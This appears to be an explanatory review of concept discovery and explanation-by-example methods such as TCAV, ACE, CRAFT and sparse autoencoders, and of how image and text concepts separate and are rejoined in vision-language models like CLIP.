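# Concept discovery in vision-language models and explanation by example

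## What do concept discovery and explanation by example do?

Concept discovery methods explain a trained neural network by searching its internal activity for recurring patterns that people might recognise, such as stripes, wheels or snow. Explanation by example is an older family of methods, which explain a prediction by showing other data relevant to it, usually training data. Researchers developed concept discovery mostly on image classifiers, which sort photographs into classes. Vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together, are harder to explain because the same concept can appear in their input as a picture or a word, and their output may be a sentence instead of a class label.

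A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them from layer to layer. The list at a given layer is the input's embedding at that layer (many papers say "activations"). An embedding of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that lie close together. A direction in this space often corresponds to a recognisable property, such as stripes, so moving an embedding in that direction makes the later layers respond as if the input were more striped. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write an image recogniser as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where the backbone $f$ turns the image $x$ into an embedding and the head $g$ turns the embedding into a prediction.

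A post-hoc method explains a model after training, without changing it. A self-interpretable model has the explanation built into the network. The main appeal of post-hoc methods is that people who already have a model that works well usually don't want to build a second one. However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation and can describe it incorrectly.

The best-known post-hoc explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps that mark the pixels a prediction depended on. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates their limits with a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled "shovel". A heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence lay, but it does not explain why an astronaut would look like a shovel to the classifier.

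### Testing a concept that people supply

One way to explain a prediction is to propose a concept and measure whether the prediction depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. She collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. She runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings at some layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

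For each zebra image she then computes

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the embedding at layer $l$ and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, up to the score for class $k$. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this holds:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

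If 80 out of 100 images are positive, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign, so a concept that slightly raises every zebra score gets the same 1.0 as one that raises them all greatly.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For zebras, "striped" passed this test, but "dotted" failed even though it had scored high at one layer.

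Their best evidence for TCAV is an experiment with an approximately known answer. They printed class names onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on caption-free pictures showed roughly whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, which is about chance. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so their result is better evidence against heatmaps than for people's ability to use TCAV.

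TCAV can also mislead. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that responds only to whether an animal is black or white, and data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector for "cat" then lies close to the vector for "white", so TCAV may well report that being a cat matters. Someone also has to think of the concepts first, and a sensible-looking list that omits one may explain nothing. In the paper's extreme case, a model computes the exclusive-or of $m$ independent yes/no features, and anyone who knows all but one of them can predict its output no better than by guessing.

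### Finding concepts without labels

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) removes the need to guess concepts in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) starts with 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and proceeds in three steps.

1. Segment the images. A fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels cuts each image up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The coarse pieces tend to hold whole objects, and the fine ones textures and colours. This makes about 7,250 segments per class.
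2. Cluster the segments in embedding space. Each segment, resized and padded with grey, goes through the classifier, and K-means clustering sorts the resulting embeddings into 25 groups around 25 centres. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre and drops groups that are too small or that come from only a few images. (A patch of grass in one photograph isn't a police-van concept.)
3. Score each cluster's importance. The segments in a cluster take the place of the analyst's hand-picked pictures, and TCAV does the rest.

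Ghorbani and colleagues applied this method to a classifier called Inception-V3, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The police logo was important for identifying police vans, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball; 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked contained a jersey. Removing the five most important concepts from test images made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This is fairly strong evidence that the clusters matter for classification, though removing parts of a photograph also makes it unusual, which could itself cause errors.

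People found the clusters coherent. About 30 participants tried to pick the odd one out of six segments, and they were right 99% of the time for the clusters and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled. They agreed less on how to describe the clusters. On average, 56% of participants described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym of it.

Ghorbani and colleagues did all of this on images because pixels are easy to group into meaningful units automatically. They tested only concepts that are groups of pixels, left text to future work, and conceded that more abstract concepts might be difficult to extract. This is a serious restriction for a VLM, since no segmentation algorithm can isolate a concept like "ownership" or "yesterday" in a photograph.

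### Codes times a dictionary

The way past this restriction is to notice that ACE's middle step never needed pixels, only embeddings. Stack $n$ embeddings of $p$ numbers each as the rows of a matrix $A$. Clustering, and most later methods of concept discovery, then look for two smaller objects whose product comes close to $A$:

$$A \approx ZD$$

Each of the $c$ rows of the dictionary $D$ is a concept direction. Row $i$ of $Z$ holds the codes for embedding $i$, which are the amounts of each concept that go into it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) both describe this common form. The methods differ in their constraints on $Z$ and $D$.

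| Method | Codes | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (in ACE) | a single 1 per embedding, zeros elsewhere | cluster centres |
| Principal component analysis | any numbers, positive or negative | directions at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (in CRAFT) | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | few non-zero entries, computed by a small network | usually many more entries than the embedding has dimensions |

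The constraints have consequences. Under K-means a segment that shows both soil and trousers has to go into one cluster, because its code has room for only one concept. Fel and colleagues count this among ACE's faults, and CRAFT is their repair. They gather the images that the model assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, since the aim is to understand the model and not the people who labelled the data. They take crops of these images, which spares them ACE's grey padding, and find non-negative codes $U$ and concept directions $W$ that minimise

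$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

This is the same product with $U$ in place of $Z$ and $W^{\top}$ in place of $D$. The expression is half the sum of squared errors over all entries. Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, and a crop can be part soil and part trousers.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each concept's codes by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the embeddings and feeds them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

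$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the random multiplier on concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. In words: hold every other concept fixed, see how much the output still varies when concept $i$ alone changes, average that over settings of the others, and divide by the total variance. For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts were ones that Fel and colleagues read as "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow from a driveway wear ski pants, and the network had probably never met an astronaut's trousers.

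Fel and colleagues also tested how well people could predict a classifier's decisions on new images after studying some of its decisions with an explanation. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had no explanation. When the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. On images of leaves, they scored 1.15 and 1.05. Both scored below 1 on two species of fox, so CRAFT's benefit seems to depend heavily on the task.

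Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the version that most recent work uses. An SAE is a small network trained to copy embeddings through a bottleneck in which few units may be active. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), lightly adapted, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

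where $x$ is an embedding, $z$ its code and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt embedding. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' sizes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains.

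A toy case with invented numbers shows the machinery. Take an embedding of three numbers, $x = (1.2,\ 2.3,\ 0.7)$, and an SAE with four latents. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent:

- latent 1 ("dirt"), weights $(1, 1, 0)$, bias $-1.5$: $1.2 + 2.3 - 1.5 = 2$
- latent 2 ("ski pants"), weights $(0, 1, 1)$, bias $-2$: $2.3 + 0.7 - 2 = 1$
- latent 3, weights $(1, 0, -1)$, bias $-1$: $1.2 - 0.7 - 1 = -0.5$, which ReLU sets to 0
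- latent 4, weights $(-1, 0, 1)$, bias $-0.5$: $-1.2 + 0.7 - 0.5 = -1$, also set to 0

The code is $(2, 1, 0, 0)$. Let the dictionary direction for dirt be $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and the one for ski pants $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, with no decoder bias. Then

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 2.2,\ 0.8)$$

The copy is off by 0.1 in two places, for a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty on the code is $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and the total loss is 0.32. If a third latent had to activate at 0.5 to correct the remaining error, it would add 0.05 to the penalty and reduce the squared error by at most 0.02, so training discourages it. The penalty therefore keeps explanations short, but it also always leaves some of the embedding unexplained.

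CRAFT has to solve an optimisation problem for each new image, whereas a trained SAE encoder produces a code in one pass, which makes SAEs practical on millions of inputs. SAEs also don't depend on which kind of model produced the embeddings. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains them on embeddings from a vision model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived copy of an older study, trains them on embeddings from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In principle, then, an SAE can also be used on a model that handles both images and text.

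### Two kinds of vision-language model

VLMs come in two main designs. One is the dual encoder, which has separate networks for images and text that produce embeddings in a shared space. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP does not generate text. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a shovel" and picks the closest match.

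CLIP's training objective is contrastive. Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs, and let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of text $j$, each scaled to length one. Write $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$ for their similarity, where $\tau$ is a learned number, the temperature, that controls how sharply differences count. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

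The first term measures how easily image $i$ can be matched to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second measures how easily text $i$ can be matched to its own image among all the images. In a batch of two pairs where every similarity is equal, each correct match has probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If matching pairs score 2 and mismatched ones 0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

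This formula only requires an image and its caption to be closer together than mismatched pairs are, so their embeddings don't have to be identical. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), and an SAE may use different latents for a photographed dog and the word "dog" (the modality split).

A generative VLM writes text. An image encoder, often taken from a dual encoder, turns the picture into a series of embeddings. A connecting layer converts these into image tokens, vectors of the size that a language model expects for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Training uses the ordinary objective of language models, next-word prediction, with the image as extra context:

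$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid \text{image tokens},\ \text{question},\ y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. The developers of LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, first trained only the connecting layer, on captioned images, and then trained it together with the language model on conversations about pictures. A model like this has no single embedding of its input. It has one for every token at every layer, so anyone who wants a matrix $A$ must first decide which of them to stack.

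### Answering with examples

The other family of explanations skips the dictionary and shows data. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, survey methods that draw real examples from the training set, and sort them by how the example relates to the query (the input under explanation) and to the model:

- Similar examples are the ones closest to the query, preferably as measured in the model's own embedding space.
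- Counterfactuals are the closest examples on which the model makes a different prediction.
- Semi-factuals are the farthest examples on which the model still makes the same prediction.
- Influential examples are the training examples whose removal would change the model most, which influence functions estimate without retraining.
- Prototypes are a small set of examples that represent a class or the whole dataset.

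Similar and influential examples are easy to confuse because both are usually shown as training images. An example is influential only if training on it affected the model, whereas a search for similar examples works just as well on photographs the model never trained on. Poché and colleagues also count concepts as an example-based format, because the easiest way to convey an unlabelled concept is to show image crops that contain it.

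In an invented example, someone gives a generative VLM the picture of the astronaut and asks, "What is this person doing?" The model answers, "Clearing snow." An explanation by concepts would list "dirt" and "ski pants", both taken from Fel and colleagues' classifier, with their strengths. An analyst could then remove "ski pants" from the embedding to see whether the answer changes. An explanation by example might show three training photographs of people in padded trousers shovelling their driveways.

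The concept answer specifies particular properties, so it can be false. It depends on someone having named the latents correctly, and it does not explain where the association between trousers and snow came from. The photographs need no names, and the reader can easily check the data they came from for astronauts. But the reader has to guess whether the photographs were relevant because of the trousers, the pale ground, or the way the person stands. Neither answer, as it stands, takes the question into account. If the user had asked where the picture was taken, the image would have been the same, but a useful explanation would have needed to be different.

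## Why do the image and text versions of one concept come apart, and can they be rejoined?

The modality split, in which an SAE has one "dog" latent for photographs and another for text, makes dual encoders harder to explain. An analyst who finds a "dog" latent by feeding in captions may remove it from a photograph's embedding and see no effect, because the photograph never activated that latent.

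### The gap between images and text

The separation begins in the embeddings, before anyone trains an SAE. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured distances between embeddings in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar dual encoder. On average, two images or two texts were closer together than an image and a text. Image embeddings lie in one narrow cone and text embeddings in another, a separation known as the modality gap.

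A toy example with invented numbers shows how a model can work well despite the gap. Let the first two numbers of an embedding stand for dog and cat content, and let the third depend only on the modality:

- photograph of a dog: $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$
- the word "dog": $(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6)$
- photograph of a cat: $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$
- the word "cat": $(0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$

The dog photograph is closer to the cat photograph, with a similarity of 0.36, than to the word "dog", with a similarity of $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. Classification still picks the right word because it compares the photograph only with the two words, and 0.28 for "dog" is well above $-0.36$ for "cat".

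The training loss doesn't penalise the gap here either. Deleting the third number from every embedding would raise every image-text similarity by 0.36, but the contrastive loss wouldn't change because it depends only on differences between competing similarities.

Since Liang and colleagues described the gap in 2022, proposed causes have included the cones themselves, the dynamics of contrastive training, and mismatched image-text pairs in the training data. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. Liang and colleagues proposed shifting the two groups of embeddings until their centres met, which would remove the gap if it were just a constant offset, as in the toy example. When Dhimoïla and colleagues tried this on real embeddings, performance dropped and the two distributions stayed clearly apart, so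 image and text embeddings must differ in more than their averages.

### The modality split

Papadimitriou and colleagues then studied what SAEs learn from such a space, using CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which is an autoregressive model rather than a dual encoder. They passed COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, through each model and trained SAEs on the resulting 600,000 embeddings. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of Top-K that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input.

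For each latent $i$ they computed a modality score,

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

which is the share of the latent's average activation that comes from images. A latent that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.9, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. In all four models the scores piled up at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues present this as histograms, not percentages, so the exact size of the majority is hard to state.

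The pattern became much stronger when they weighted each latent by its average activation, which they call its energy. This weighting gives a few latents nearly all the influence. In an SAE with 4,096 latents trained on SigLIP2, the top 512 accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Some of these latents may only reconstruct the offset between images and text, in which case the weighted histogram partly measures the modality gap again.

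An unbalanced training set doesn't seem to explain the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures, ranging from five images per caption to five captions per image. The numbers of image latents and text latents shifted with the mixture, but the most active latents stayed much the same.

Their most puzzling result is that many latents had directions that barely separated images from text, even though most latents activated for only one modality. They projected embeddings onto each direction and checked how well the result separated the two. Many directions scored close to 50%, which is chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

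Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule. Suppose a Top-K SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the "dog" latent scores 0.5 before the cut on both a photograph and its caption. If the top two other latents score 0.6 and 0.4 on the photograph, the SAE keeps "dog". If the top two others score 0.7 and 0.6 on the caption, the SAE sets "dog" to zero. The "dog" direction is the same distance from both embeddings, but the latent is active only on the photograph, so it looks like an image latent. Under BatchTopK, a slightly lower score on captions could have the same effect.

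If most latents are specific to one modality, something still has to connect them. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the connection between latent $i$ in images and latent $j$ in text with a bridge score,

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The expectation is over matching pairs, and $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the cosine between the two dictionary directions. The score is high when two latents tend to activate together and have similar directions. The resulting links are often many-to-many. For example, a visual latent for surfboards connects to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions.

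### One code, two sets of directions

The sparsity rule is not the only possible culprit. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the image and text versions of a concept often point in different directions to begin with. They write the embeddings of a matching image and text as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

The code $z$ is the same in both sums because the picture and the caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. The unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the directions of concept $i$ in images and in text. Earlier attempts to rejoin the image and text versions of a concept assumed that $\phi_i = \psi_i$. Lee and colleagues call a difference between the two directions cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

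To test for it, they took COCO embeddings from four dual encoders (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2). For each model, they trained one SAE on the image embeddings and another on the text embeddings, each with 8,192 latents. Each SAE had to fit only one modality, so its dictionary directions should be reasonable estimates of $\phi_i$ or $\psi_i$. They then correlated each image latent's activations with each text latent's across matching image-text pairs, and took a high correlation as a sign that the two latents represented the same concept.

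If shared concepts had shared directions, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between highly correlated latents would be near zero. Distances did shrink as correlation rose, but in all four models they stayed centred on a positive value, even for correlations of 0.8 or more. Larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. A pair for "policeman" had a distance of 0.50. The baseball pair illustrates the result, but its correlation is too low to place it in the most highly correlated group, which the test depends on.

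Some of this distance could be noise, because two SAEs don't learn identical directions even from the same data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their SigLIP2 SAE with different random seeds, the 512 most active latents matched with an average similarity of 0.92. A distance of 0.42 is much larger than that mismatch. But rarely used latents matched far less well, so for a rare concept the measured distance could be mostly noise.

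The same embeddings can also be described in more than one way. In the toy example, the dog photograph and the word "dog" can share the direction $(1, 0, 0)$, with an "image" latent and a "text" latent supplying the third number. Alternatively, they can have separate dog directions, $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$ and $(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6)$, with a cosine of 0.28. Both descriptions reconstruct the embeddings perfectly. Lee and colleagues prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but they assume that each image and its caption have identical codes, which excludes the description with separate "image" and "text" latents. In practice, their SAEs have bias terms that can absorb a constant offset, so the measured distances probably don't reflect only the average gap.

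### What an SAE does with two directions

Suppose the image and text directions for baseball really have a cosine of 0.58. In two dimensions, they could be $\phi = (1,\ 0)$ for the image and $\psi = (0.58,\ 0.81)$ for the text, about 54 degrees apart. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs both perfectly.

If the SAE has to use a single latent for both, the best it can do is the direction halfway between them:

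$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\|\phi + \psi\|} = (0.89,\ 0.46)$$

Projecting either vector onto $w$ gives 0.89. The squared length that survives is

$$(\phi \cdot w)^2 = \frac{1 + 0.58}{2} = 0.79$$

so the shared latent keeps 79% of each vector's squared length and loses 21%. It also rebuilds the photograph and the word as exactly the same vector, $0.89\,w = (0.79,\ 0.41)$, and the difference between them disappears.

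Lee and colleagues extend this to a whole dictionary. Their proof assumes very sparse codes, so that an embedding with any active concept almost always has just one, and the total error is the sum of the errors on the separate directions. Each of the $n$ concepts has two directions, one for images and one for text, so an SAE with at least $2n$ latents can give each direction its own latent and bring the leading part of the error to zero. Reconstruction alone therefore leads to a modality split, because the loss doesn't reward using one latent for both versions of a concept.

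Making the dictionary smaller does not reliably rejoin the image and text versions of a concept. An SAE with fewer than $2n$ latents has to merge some directions, and it merges those that add the least reconstruction error. If two equally important directions have cosine $\rho$, sharing a latent adds a total error of $1 - \rho$, which is 0.42 for the two baseball directions. As an invented example, suppose the directions for baseball photographs and softball photographs have a cosine of 0.9. Merging those two adds an error of only 0.10. An SAE with too few latents would therefore combine the baseball and softball photographs and leave the word "baseball" on its own latent, so the modality split would remain and the image latent would cover two sports.

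But different directions are probably not the only cause of the problem. Dhimoïla and colleagues made artificial embeddings in which shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities. A standard SAE still scored only 0.29 for how well the usage of its latents matched the true concepts, compared with about 0.82 when the directions differed. Lee and colleagues' SAE, however, did well on artificial data with identical directions. The two groups generated their data differently and used different kinds of SAE, so it is hard to tell which result applies to CLIP.

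### Penalties that pull the codes together

The most direct remedy is to train one SAE on matching image-text pairs and penalise it when the two codes in a pair use different latents. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that overlapping codes are possible in principle. They start with a dictionary that reconstructs $n$ matching pairs exactly but in which an image and a text never share an active latent. If the embeddings in each pair are at least somewhat similar, another dictionary exists in which the codes of every pair overlap, with at most one more active latent per embedding. However, the new dictionary has one extra entry for every pair, which means a million extra entries for a million captioned images, so the proof doesn't show that a shared dictionary of manageable size exists.

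Their method adds a group-sparse penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{(z_i^{\text{image}})^2 + (z_i^{\text{text}})^2}$$

Suppose baseball has strength 1 in both a photograph and its caption. The sum is $1 + 1 = 2$ if the photograph and caption use separate latents, and $\sqrt{1 + 1} \approx 1.41$ if they share one. Sharing gives the smaller sum, so training moves the codes toward the same latents. Kaushik and colleagues combine the penalty with random masking across each pair, and give each modality its own bias vector, which can account for the constant part of the gap. They report more shared concepts and fewer dead latents (ones that never activate) than with a standard SAE, both in CLIP and in CLAP, a similar model for audio and text.

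When the image and text directions differ, the penalty can increase reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues derive this effect for a single concept. With a cosine of 0.58 between the directions and a penalty strength of $\lambda = 1$, two separate latents give a loss of $2\lambda = 2$, all of it from the penalty. A shared latent gives 0.42 in reconstruction error plus $1.26\lambda$ in penalty, for a total of 1.68. Switching the concept off altogether gives a loss of 2.

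- Below $\lambda = 0.57$, two latents are cheapest and the split remains.
- Between 0.57 and 1.26, one shared latent is cheapest and each vector loses 21% of its squared length.
- Above 1.26, the SAE does best by ignoring baseball completely.

The thresholds depend on the cosine, so no single $\lambda$ suits every concept in a dictionary.

Dhimoïla and colleagues derive a different penalty from the Iso-Energy assumption, which is that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy (its latent's average squared activation) in both. The penalty is lower when the codes of a matching image-text pair have a higher cosine similarity. They add it to a matching pursuit SAE, which builds its code one latent at a time. The SAE picks the latent that best fits the embedding, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

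They compared this SAE with an unpenalised one on a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders. Reconstruction was only slightly worse with the penalty. The share of variance explained fell from 0.859 to 0.837 in the smaller CLIP model and by 0.012 or less in the others. To see which latents connected images to text, they divided the alignment explained by shared latents by the alignment explained by latents specific to one modality. In the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.2. They describe the increase as more than tenfold across models, but in their own figures the other five ratios rose only by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. Without the penalty, the ratio was already above 1 in four of the six models, which suggests that the split was never as complete as it appears in the energy-weighted histograms.

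The penalty's weight is only about 0.0001. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, directions with a cosine of 0.58 would merge only above a weight of about 0.53. Even allowing for differences in how the two groups scale their losses, Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty looks far too weak to force such directions together. More likely, it steers training toward a dictionary with more shared latents, among the many that reconstruct the embeddings about equally well. This would also explain why the penalty barely worsens reconstruction.

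After identifying the shared latents, Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted the rest from every code and rebuilt the embeddings. This nearly closed the gap between image and text embeddings. Retrieval barely changed in five of the six models, where their measure of recall fell by at most 0.021. In the smaller CLIP model it fell by 0.125, so the deleted latents evidently helped retrieval there.

Deleting them also made it easier to edit an embedding with words. For example, someone might add the text "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby, hoping to find a sapphire. The text also adds its own modality-specific content, which moves the sum outside the range of real images. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the content that text shares with images, a score for how far such sums fell outside that range dropped from 0.97 to 0.77 in the smaller CLIP model and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP2.

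### One encoder and two decoders

The 21% loss arises because each latent has only one dictionary direction. An SAE with a shared encoder and separate decoders avoids this loss. The encoder can respond to both baseball vectors with the same value, 0.89. The image decoder then outputs $\phi$ and the text decoder outputs $\psi$, each rescaled to the right length, so both vectors are reconstructed exactly.

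VL-SAE, an autoencoder from 2025, has this design. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three decoders: one for text, one for the original visual features and one for visual features adapted to language. However, separate decoders make it easier for latent 7 to mean baseball in images and something else in text, since each decoder can decode it differently. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that shared latents don't guarantee shared meaning, so they train the codes of matching pairs to agree. They also train each latent's activations on images to correlate with its own activations on text and not with those of other latents.

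Their evidence comes from a different kind of system, which connects a frozen vision model trained without text (DINOv2) to a frozen language model (Vicuna). On COCO captions, it scored 0.56 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 0.51 for the best of seven other ways to connect the two models. CIDEr doesn't measure how many latents keep their meaning across modalities, so the remedy still needs to be tested for that on a dual encoder like CLIP.

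### Matching two dictionaries afterwards

Lee and colleagues' own solution is to relabel the latents without changing their directions. They train one SAE on images and another on text, as in their test for heterogeneity, and compute the correlation between every image latent and every text latent on matching image-text pairs. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning partners one to one, then finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. If image latent 1789 and text latent 1654 both respond to baseball, the text latent gets the image latent's number, which doesn't change either SAE's reconstructions.

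They compared this with the two penalties using CLIP embeddings, training on about 2.8 million captioned images and keeping the total number of SAE parameters equal. The retrieval columns show how often the top result on COCO was correct when they searched with sparse codes instead of embeddings.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
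| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores of the best alternative without increasing reconstruction error. The group-sparse penalty did slightly better on ImageNet but raised reconstruction error by about a sixth. The energy penalty made retrieval worse, though this may not be a fair test, since Lee and colleagues added it to a Top-K SAE rather than the matching pursuit SAE that Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for. Matching also kept its advantage on larger CLIP and OpenCLIP models. Its lead over the penalties narrowed with 64 active latents instead of 32.

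The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, a single SAE whose split latents are matched after training, for example by linking its "dog" latent for photographs to its "dog" latent for text. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from training two SAEs and how much from the matching.

All of the scores are also low in absolute terms. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 68.8% on ImageNet for a CLIP model of the same size with its ordinary embeddings, and 56.4% on finding COCO captions for a larger one. The set-ups differ, but the sparse codes have clearly lost much of the information CLIP uses to match images to text, so an explanation based on them could miss the reason for a match.

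Matched latents are more convincing as a tool for steering. To steer a photograph's embedding toward "dog", Lee and colleagues find the text latent that best distinguishes captions that mention dogs, look up its matched image latent, and add that latent's direction to the embedding. They did this for COCO's 80 object categories, with 100 starting images per category that didn't contain the object. Searches with the steered embeddings ranked images of the target object higher than when the steering used either penalty method.

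The matching relies on two latents activating together, so it can pair latents with different meanings. For example, a latent for baseball gloves in photographs will activate alongside a latent for the word "baseball". The algorithm also gives each latent only one partner, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found that one visual latent often corresponds to a cluster of text latents. Lee and colleagues expect the method to do worse on noisy or loosely matched captions.

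### Building sparsity into training

All these remedies explain a model after it has been trained. Qin and colleagues instead train a new CLIP model, Sparse CLIP, whose embeddings are sparse from the start. They add a ReLU after the last layer, which sets negative values to zero, and use 72 times as many output dimensions as the usual design, for a total of 55,296. Each dimension then serves as a latent.

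The contrastive loss encourages a photograph and its caption to share active dimensions. The similarity of two non-negative embeddings is a sum of non-negative products, so if the pair shares no active dimensions, its similarity is zero, the lowest possible value, and the loss is high. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct each embedding, so its loss does not encourage this sharing. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that non-negative contrastive learning is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, the method behind CRAFT.

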